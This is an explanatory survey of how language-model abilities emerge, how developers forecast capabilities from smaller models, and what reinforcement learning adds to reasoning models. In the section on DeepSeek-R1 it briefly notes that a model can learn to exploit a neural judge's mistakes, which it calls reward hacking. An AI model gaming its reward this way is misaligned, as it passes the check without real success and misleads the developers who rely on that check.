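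The change inside such a network is more gradual. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how small transformers did addition modulo a fixed number. The networks represented numbers as positions on a circle and added them by rotation, much as moving a clock's hour hand forward five hours adds five. The researchers could then measure how much of this mechanism was present at each stage of training. The network first memorised answers, then developed the rotation mechanism while its accuracy on new problems stayed low. Accuracy rose only towards the end, when the network shed the memorised answers.

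As in the argument about scoring, a steady process underlies a sudden rise. But Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished network before they could measure that process. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks, researchers usually derive such measures at the end of training and then apply them to earlier versions of the network. Until someone has done this for a skill, the only visible sign of the skill is the sudden rise.

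Grokking needs rather special conditions. Power and colleagues saw it when the network had barely enough examples to find the rule. When they gave it more examples, its scores on old and new problems rose closer together in time. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that grokking depends on weight decay, a pressure towards small parameters, and occurs only when that pressure is within a narrow range. Language models also differ from these networks in that they train on far more text than they can memorise. Du and colleagues suggest that a model might still grok one pattern, such as addition, while it is far from mastering the rest of its text, but they did not test this.

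### Induction heads

A second abrupt change occurs in language models themselves, early in training. A transformer contains attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens the network uses when it predicts the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies one kind, the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If a story mentions a character called Ada Quill and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that the model predicts "Quill" next.

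This requires two heads in different layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Quill" is marked as having followed "Ada". When the model reaches the second "Ada", the other head attends to the token marked as following an earlier "Ada", which is "Quill", and copies it. The method works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so it may be a basis for the in-context learning that Brown and colleagues studied in GPT-3.

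Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. To measure in-context learning, they compared the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th, because a model that uses context well should predict later tokens better. In every model with more than one layer, this measure improved sharply during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. The change was large enough to cause a bump in the overall loss curve. Models with one layer, which cannot combine heads across layers to form induction heads, showed no such change.

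When Olsson and colleagues changed the network's design so that induction heads could form sooner, in-context learning also improved sooner. Removing the heads from small models after training eliminated much of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was only correlational, so induction heads may be just one of several mechanisms there.

Later work on simplified tasks strengthens the case that the heads cause the sudden improvement. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied networks that had to label items using examples in the prompt. The networks first guessed between the labels they had been shown, then suddenly reached 99.99 per cent accuracy as the heads formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a small network to 19 adjustable quantities, three of which make up an induction head. Training only those three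 produced nearly the same sudden drop in loss.

All this happens as a single model trains, while Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. The two are connected because small models may learn a pattern late or not at all. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned it, while some smaller ones never did. The larger models also learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds.

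The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. When Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the version just before it, they recovered most of the improvement. The earlier version had therefore mainly lacked attention to the right tokens. The models are tiny by current standards, and most of the tests used a single prompt. Still, the experiment links the abrupt learning that Olsson and colleagues saw with the luck that Zhao and colleagues measured. Baherwani and colleagues dated each model's success to when the right token became the most likely one. That test is all-or-nothing, but the jump also appears in the token's probability, which is a continuous measure.

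### Tasks that need several skills at once

An ability can also appear late because it depends on several others. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, a study of image generators, has a simple model of this. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) assumes that a network has a probability p of learning each basic skill in any one step of training and never forgets it. The probability that it has learned a particular skill by step t is then 1 − (1 − p)^t. For a task that needs n independent skills, the probability of having them all is

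P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.1, the probability that the network has learned a given skill is 41 per cent after 5 steps, 65 per cent after 10, 88 per cent after 20 and 99 per cent after 40. The probability that it has learned all five skills needed for a task is 1, 12, 52 and 93 per cent at the same points. The network learns individual skills fastest at the beginning, when it is still very unlikely to have all five, and most of its improvement on the task comes after that learning has slowed.

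The formula has the same shape as Schaeffer's p^L, but partial credit may not be available as a remedy. A tester can score a sum by counting the correct digits, but to give partial credit for a proof or a large program, they would need to know which skills the task requires. Windows on Theory points out that people often cannot identify those skills until somebody has solved the task. If testers knew the skills, they could test smaller models on each one. The quantization model, with its many separate units of skill, would produce the same kind of delay.

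*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) predicts that if a model is reasonably good at individual skills, scaling it up tenfold should make it about as good at pairs of skills, and another tenfold increase should do the same for groups of four. A thousand skills form about 500,000 pairs and 41 billion groups of four, far more than any training text could demonstrate one by one. The theory relies on simplifying assumptions about how texts combine skills, so its scaling figures are illustrative.

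Broad tests can hide these delays. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) treats a test with varied questions as a weighted average of many such curves. It concludes that the average rises more smoothly than its parts, because performance improves early on questions that need few skills and late on those that need many. Scores on a large exam can therefore rise gradually even if performance on particular kinds of question improves abruptly.

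### A dispute about the word

Some of the disagreement is about the word "emergence". Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, object that scientists in their field don't use it to mean a sudden or surprising rise in a score. Engineers can predict how water will flow using its pressure and total mass, without tracking individual molecules. For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence requires a simpler description of this kind, which ignores most of the details and still predicts what the system will do, but the change doesn't have to be sudden or surprising.

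They also distinguish systems in which simple parts produce complex behaviour, such as molecules in a fluid, from systems that absorb structure from a complex environment. A language model is the second kind, because its abilities depend on the knowledge in its training text. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to find new, compact representations inside the network as well as good performance. By this standard, the rotation mechanism that Nanda and colleagues found is a better candidate for emergence than GPT-3's score on three-digit addition, even though the score jumped and the mechanism developed gradually.

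Some people who study emergence disagree with this objection. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering physics, biology and sociology, accepts the definition of Wei and colleagues and treats their comparison with a phase transition as more than a metaphor. The objection is sound as far as vocabulary goes, and it explains why people often mean different things when they call an ability emergent. But it doesn't affect whether a larger model will be able to do something its predecessor could not.

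### Which claims survive

Everyone in this dispute agrees that large models can do things that small ones cannot. The most doubtful claim is that each ability appears suddenly at a characteristic size. That size varies with the training text, the amount of training and the random seed. For GPT-3's arithmetic, much of the apparent jump came from exact-match scoring and a gap in the range of model sizes.

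The evidence also contradicts the opposite claim, that all abilities improve smoothly under a suitable score. Du and colleagues found long periods without progress under continuous scores, and Zhao and colleagues still found a split between successful and failed runs when they measured loss. Some skills seem to be all or nothing in a given small model. We do not know whether the same is true of the largest models, because no one has trained hundreds of them with different seeds.

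There is a stronger case that new abilities are unpredictable than that they appear suddenly. Even where a steady process underlies a jump, researchers have usually found it after the jump, using a score or an internal measurement designed for a skill they already knew about. To predict GPT-3's arithmetic from smaller models, someone would have had to think of testing arithmetic, count correct digits instead of correct answers, and work out how far the trend would continue.

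## What can be forecast before a model is trained

Developers can forecast a language model's final loss from training runs thousands of times smaller. They can also forecast some test scores if the smaller models have a little of the skill. When no existing model does better than chance, published forecasts have worked only for models trained with up to about four times as much compute as existing ones. Researchers also extrapolate from the dates on which past models reached certain scores. This requires no access to a developer's training runs, but the forecast depends heavily on which years they include.

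### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the company wanted small runs to show how the large one would turn out. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how it forecast the final loss. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

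L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is compute, b is negative and c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The loss was for predicting OpenAI's own internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on part of HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. It took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged these and reversed the sign. In models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the result followed a power law, αC^(−k), where C is compute. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplied this value by 0.7, for example, a thousandfold increase would lower it from 3 to 1.03, and the typical pass rate would rise from 5 to 36 per cent.

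This method needs a pass rate above zero, so OpenAI used only problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI was therefore forecasting the growth of a skill that its small models already had, which is easier than forecasting when a missing skill will appear.

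OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging bets, as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. If a man takes a bet with a 90 per cent chance of losing $100 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $10, the bet is bad even if he wins, because it loses $89 on average. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the examples in the prompt are correct but misleading, since all the good bets win and all the bad bets lose. A model can therefore wrongly learn to judge each bet by its outcome. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, and extrapolating from their scores would have suggested that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it reversed the trend.

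### Where the chain from compute to score breaks

Forecasting a test score takes several steps. Compute determines a model's average loss fairly precisely, and a lower average loss usually means that the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer to a given question. On a multiple-choice test, the score also depends on how that probability compares with those of the other options.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024) followed these steps in five families of public models on twelve multiple-choice tests. For each question, they measured how closely the score tracked training compute within a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. When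 they divided that probability by the total for all the options, only 40 per cent of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.010 and the wrong answer 0.005. (Both are low because the model could also continue the text in thousands of other ways.) A larger model gives them 0.040 and 0.050. The right answer is now four times as probable, but its share of the two options' combined probability has fallen from 67 to 44 per cent, so the larger model gets the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong options usually gain probability together as compute grows, but that for any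 given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, because a shift of probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. The Brier score, which can make a jump disappear, also helps little because it too depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, though they don't know whether anyone can do this accurately.

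### How often test scores follow a trend

To find out how common predictable tasks are, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier study that had tested models of many sizes on 46 tasks. The standard forecast assumes that

score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

so that the score is a straight line once the loss has been transformed. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent, fitted this line closely. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose in an S-shaped curve.

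The result also depended on which text the researchers used to measure the loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on the RedPajama text collection did better than models trained on the C4 collection when the two had equal losses on C4 text. When they had equal losses on programming code, the models trained on C4 did better.

Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of them behaved differently there. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study and followed a clean line in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in the second study only because the models there covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39 per cent figure therefore describes one set of models and tests, and a wider range of models might turn some of the failures into successes.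 But it shows that a developer can't assume a task will follow a trend without checking.

Even the loss is harder to forecast from small models than the GPT-4 result suggests. In the 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues had to try hundreds of combinations of training settings per model size to get a reliable scaling law. Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Without a long search, a researcher is likely to compare a badly tuned small model with a well-tuned larger one, and the fitted curve will then reflect differences in tuning as well as size.

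Even with thorough tuning, long extrapolations were unreliable. When the researchers repeated the fit with different samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because the estimates of the unavoidable loss varied widely. This affected a comparison between two ways of arranging a transformer's layers. The design that was behind would eventually overtake the other if each had its own unavoidable loss, but never if both had the same one. OpenAI's forecast over a factor of 10,000 shows that a developer can do better, but the company published no details of its training method, so outsiders cannot tell how much tuning the forecast required.

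### Using the scores of existing models

Training hundreds of small models is expensive, but other people have already trained and tested hundreds of public ones. These models' compute figures are not directly comparable, because some developers get much more skill from the same compute than others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoided this problem by using the models' scores on common tests as the measure of scale.

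They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. A statistical method called principal component analysis reduced the scores to three numbers per model, S₁, S₂ and S₃, which accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation. The first number, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80 per cent. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. To forecast performance on a new task, the researchers fitted

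log(p / (1 − p)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

where p is the score on the task, between 0 and 1. The left side is the log-odds of success.

Within a model family, the three numbers rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Suppose a model scores 5 per cent and each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the log-odds of its score. The score then rises to 28 per cent with ten times the compute and to 74 per cent with a hundred times. Scores from 77 models are enough to fill in the curve between these points.

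Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. It accurately forecast scores on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. It could often forecast where scores would rise, even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. Forecasts from compute alone had much larger errors. The formula also forecast GPT-4's overall score on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, using data from models no better than GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 was the only model used to test the forecasts on one collection and one of two on the other.

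The researchers published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held up well, so the formulas are less likely to fit only the old data. But they require the new model's scores on the common tests, because they forecast its performance on another task from how good it is at mathematics and programming. For a model that does not exist yet, a developer would first have to forecast the three numbers from the planned compute, which adds a source of error.

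### Fine-tuning as an early warning

If every existing model scores at chance on a task, there is no trend to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) created a trend by fine-tuning small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher pre-training loss than they would have with prompts alone, and more examples moved this point further towards weaker models.

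1. Take many saved versions of a small model from different stages of its training, and fine-tune each on different numbers of examples, D.
2. Describe the score as A × max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the pre-training loss. The score stays at its floor, B, until the loss falls below E, and then rises in a straight line.
3. Fit the way E moves with the number of examples, using E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.
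4. Set D to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the loss at which models should begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted this law to versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the right loss. That is a fairly loose margin, since the predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 0.026 nats (though on different text). The researchers then removed the most advanced versions from the fit to see how far ahead the method worked. The lead, measured in compute, was 4.3 times on MMLU exam questions, 3.9 times on mathematical word problems, 2.3 times on judging grammar and 1.9 times on common-sense questions. On the word problems, one forecast missed the margin, though the forecasts on either side of it succeeded.

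They also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent. They forecast that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size, so nobody can check the forecast. Snell and colleagues also don't know why fine-tuning moves the point at which models begin to succeed. It may speed up the learning of a skill or bring out one that the model already has. The difference matters to safety testers, because in the second case anyone willing to fine-tune the small model could already use it for the task.

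### Following an expert's solution

A model that cannot solve a problem may still be good at predicting the next step of someone else's solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used this to measure progress before it appears in test scores. They gave models worked solutions, mostly written by stronger language models, and recorded at every token how much probability the model gave to the solution's next token, how highly it ranked that token and how uncertain it was. They combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving more weight to rare ones, to produce 80 proxy metrics.

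The researchers first tried to rank 18 models on six hard tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. They used four of the tests to learn how to combine the proxies, then applied the combination to the other two. The combined proxies reached a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. The loss on ordinary web text reached 0.36 and the best single proxy 0.54, so most of the improvement over the loss came from combining several proxies.

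They also forecast the scores of one model with 7 billion parameters on ten easier multiple-choice tests. They used its first 80,000 training steps to predict its scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times the compute. The average error was 2.4 percentage points for the proxies, 5.9 for a forecast from the loss and 5.5 for a forecast from compute. But the proxies had the smallest error on only five of the ten tests:

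| Test | Error from proxies | Error from loss | Error from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Challenge (harder science questions) | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC Easy (easier science questions) | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |

The proxies' advantage is that they rarely miss badly, while the other two methods sometimes miss by ten points or more. Patel and colleagues point out that no single proxy works best everywhere and that all the long-range forecasts come from one model's training run. They have not shown that proxies can forecast a larger model's performance from smaller models, or that they work for agent tasks.

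### Time horizons

Outsiders seldom know how much compute or what data a company will use, but they can plot the abilities of released models against time and extend the line. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, does this with the 50 per cent time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds half the time.

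METR pays no attention to how long the model itself takes. It times people with the relevant skills on tasks in software and AI research, which range from a second to many hours. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, each model then tries each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. This curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

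where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and s is the steepness. If h is four hours and s is 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. The formula has the same shape as the one for a Go player's expected score, with tasks in place of opponents.

From 2019 to early 2025, the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) then revised the set of tasks, increasing it from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimates changed, some by more than half:

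| Model | Release | Horizon with old tasks, minutes | Horizon with new tasks, minutes | Confidence interval with new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

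With the new tasks, the doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Extending the line from Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026 gives a horizon of about 22 hours at the slowest rate, 45 hours at the middle rate and 122 hours at the fastest.

Results from the first months of 2026 fit the faster rates better. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post, describes a forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a low guess of 15 hours and a high guess of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Even a doubling time of 89 days would have predicted only nine or ten hours. The post cautions against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because the task set contains few tasks of that length. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest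 tasks and estimated the rest.

A trend over time also combines several causes, such as larger budgets, better data and new training methods, and will continue only as long as they do. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that the rapid growth since 2024 comes partly from companies spending a quickly rising share of their compute on reinforcement learning. Once that share is large, it can't keep growing at the same rate, so progress may slow again. The trend also describes one kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that all the original tasks involved software engineering or research, and that AI systems' abilities vary greatly between types of task.

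### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results on 41 benchmarks from many fields into one number. It links the benchmarks through models that have been run on several of them. A simple average would not work, because few models have been run on every benchmark and old benchmarks become too easy to distinguish new models. If a model scores 90 per cent on benchmark A and 40 per cent on benchmark B, then B is harder. If a newer model scores 80 per cent on B and 30 per cent on benchmark C, then C is harder still, and the newer model can be placed on the same scale as the older one even though it was never run on A.

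Each test has its own logistic curve, which converts a model's index value into an expected score. On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, for example, the expected score is 12 per cent for a model at 130, 50 per cent for one at 150 and 73 per cent for one at 160. The index's units are arbitrary. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the scale is defined by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 (medium setting) at 150.

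Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, partly from internal tests. In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about one point above the straight line through the company's earlier models, which is within the usual scatter, but Claude Mythos Preview (discussed in a later section) scored clearly above the line. A model can therefore depart from a trend that had held for years, and the index doesn't show why.

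*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a step on the index depends on the assumptions of the statistical model, so a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 140 to 150. Developers also train with popular benchmarks in mind. The apparent acceleration in 2024, which appears in both the index and METR's time horizons, could therefore come partly from a flaw shared by both measures. Some tests are also trivial for humans and hard for AI, which doesn't fit a scale with a single order of difficulty. The four-axis version, which gives each model four numbers, deals with some of this but no longer provides a single trend line to extrapolate.

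### Forecasts need a named task

Every forecast of a particular ability requires someone to choose a test first. Ruan's formula needs weaker models' scores on the task to forecast stronger models' scores. Snell's method needs hundreds of training examples, Patel's needs worked solutions, and METR has to find and time people who can do the tasks. The loss and the Epoch index can forecast general progress without a chosen task, but not which new abilities a better model will have.

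A company worried about a particular danger, such as a model helping people break into computer networks, can write a test for it and try these methods. It cannot do so for an ability nobody has thought of. OpenAI, for example, had little reason to think of French when it trained GPT-2.

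## What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Since late 2024, developers have trained the leading language models in two large stages. They pre-train a model on text, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. The same network now receives both the kind of training that made AlphaZero strong at chess and the kind that made GPT-3 broad. RL makes the network far more reliable at the tasks it practises, largely by getting it to use skills it already had but rarely showed. Improvement in other fields is uneven, and training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour in ways its developers did not intend.

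### Sample, verify, reinforce

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of the method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they took DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training, and trained it by RL without showing it any worked solutions. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step had four parts:

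1. The model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The prompt told it to reason first and then give a final answer.
2. A program checked the answers. It compared mathematical results with the known solution and ran computer code on test cases. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for keeping to the required format.
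3. The algorithm compared each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of all 16 answers to the same question. The answer's advantage is A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The algorithm adjusted the parameters to make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable, and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less probable. It limited the size of each change and penalised the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

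Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and ignore the format reward. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

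This kind of RL therefore needs a model that sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek's model started at 15.6 per cent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. After 10,400 training steps, it scored 77.9 per cent. Taking its most common answer from several attempts at each question raised the score to 86.7 per cent.

As in Go, only the final result earns a reward. Self-play generates its own games, but DeepSeek had to collect questions with checkable answers. It left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check. It also avoided using a neural network to judge the model's reasoning, because a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking).

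During training, R1-Zero began to stop partway through a solution, check what it had written and try another approach, although nobody had programmed or directly rewarded this. Guo and colleagues found that the use of ten words that suggest such checking, including "mistake", "verify" and "wrong", rose five- to sevenfold. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Checking took longer but led to more correct answers, so RL reinforced it.

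The habit probably came partly from the pre-training text, which included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. So the base model had already been trained on many examples of careful reasoning. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200. Answers became much longer at that point, which may explain part of the late rise in "wait".

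### A ceiling that depends on the method

R1-Zero's RL took about 101,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that this was 3.75 per cent of the compute used for pre-training. Developers have since increased RL compute quickly. OpenAI, for example, used more than ten times as much for its model o3 as for its predecessor o1.

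To find out what the extra compute buys, Khatri's team spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training language models on mathematics problems. They fitted the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount of RL compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the curve is S-shaped.

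Suppose a model starts at 30 per cent, has a ceiling of 61 per cent, and gets halfway between the two after 2,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. It scores 46 per cent after 2,000 hours, 58 per cent after 20,000 and just under 61 per cent after 200,000, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds less than three points.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and extended it to 100,000. The later results followed the prediction closely. This extrapolation, by a factor of 2, was much shorter than OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, which covered a factor of 10,000. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the forecast concerned a skill the model was being trained in.

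*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted similar curves to the first 200 steps of two RL runs and extended them to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The forecasts held up for mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning. Progress in one run stayed close to a straight line, while progress in the other began to level off towards a ceiling. Before it levelled off, the formulas for these two shapes had been almost indistinguishable.

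The S-curve has the same form as Neumann and Gros's formula for a board-game player's expected score. The set of problems corresponds to an opponent of fixed strength, with C_mid in place of the opponent's compute. In Hex, the ceiling is perfect play, whatever the learning method, whereas a language model's ceiling in these experiments was far below 100 per cent and depended on how the researchers trained it. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other choices, such as the order of the problems, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling.

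A language model can therefore stop improving during RL even when there is more to learn from the task. The base model may be too weak, or the training method may fail to draw out everything the model could learn. Khatri's team found that a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute.

Researchers can use chess to study the effect of pre-training separately. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. The pre-training loss predicted a model's performance after a given amount of RL, and models with more pre-training also improved faster during RL. AlphaZero could start from random play because even a random chess game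 ends in a result, but a language model that produced random tokens would practically never solve a mathematics problem.

### New abilities or old ones used more often?

RL might teach a model to solve problems that it could not solve before, or make it more likely to produce solutions that it could already find with luck. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these explanations by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time, its chance of at least one success is

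1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a 72 per cent chance of at least one success in 128.

RL can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt at each problem (pass@1) but lower its score when it gets many (such as pass@256). For example, a base model might solve one of a test's two problems 20 per cent of the time and the other 2 per cent of the time. Its pass@1 would be 11 per cent, and its pass@256 more than 99 per cent. If, after RL, the model solved the easier problem 60 per cent of the time and never solved the other, its pass@1 would rise to 30 per cent, but its pass@256 would fall to 50 per cent.

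Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its RL-trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. The base models' results do not seem to come from lucky guesses. The researchers read one base model's solutions to 25 very hard problems it had solved, and for 24 of the problems they found at least one solution with valid reasoning.

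Yue's team concluded that RL made models better at finding solutions within the base model's range, but often narrowed that range. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's worked answers, did extend the range. This fits how the methods work, since RL can reinforce only what the model produces, while distillation can train it on solutions it would never have written.

Later experiments found exceptions. Cheng and colleagues confirmed that models with a higher pass@1 often have a lower pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics problems raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. RL can let a model solve more problems in a realistic number of attempts if it makes a very rare but useful strategy more common.

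They also compared one model's strategies before and after RL, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7 per cent of the answers after RL used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 answers. The experiment shows that RL made these strategies much more likely, but not that they were new to the model, because some might have turned up in a larger sample.

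On easy puzzles in the chess experiments, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could bring out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced some wrong moves. Shen and colleagues think this mixture explains why RL reliably improves a model's first attempt but not its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts.

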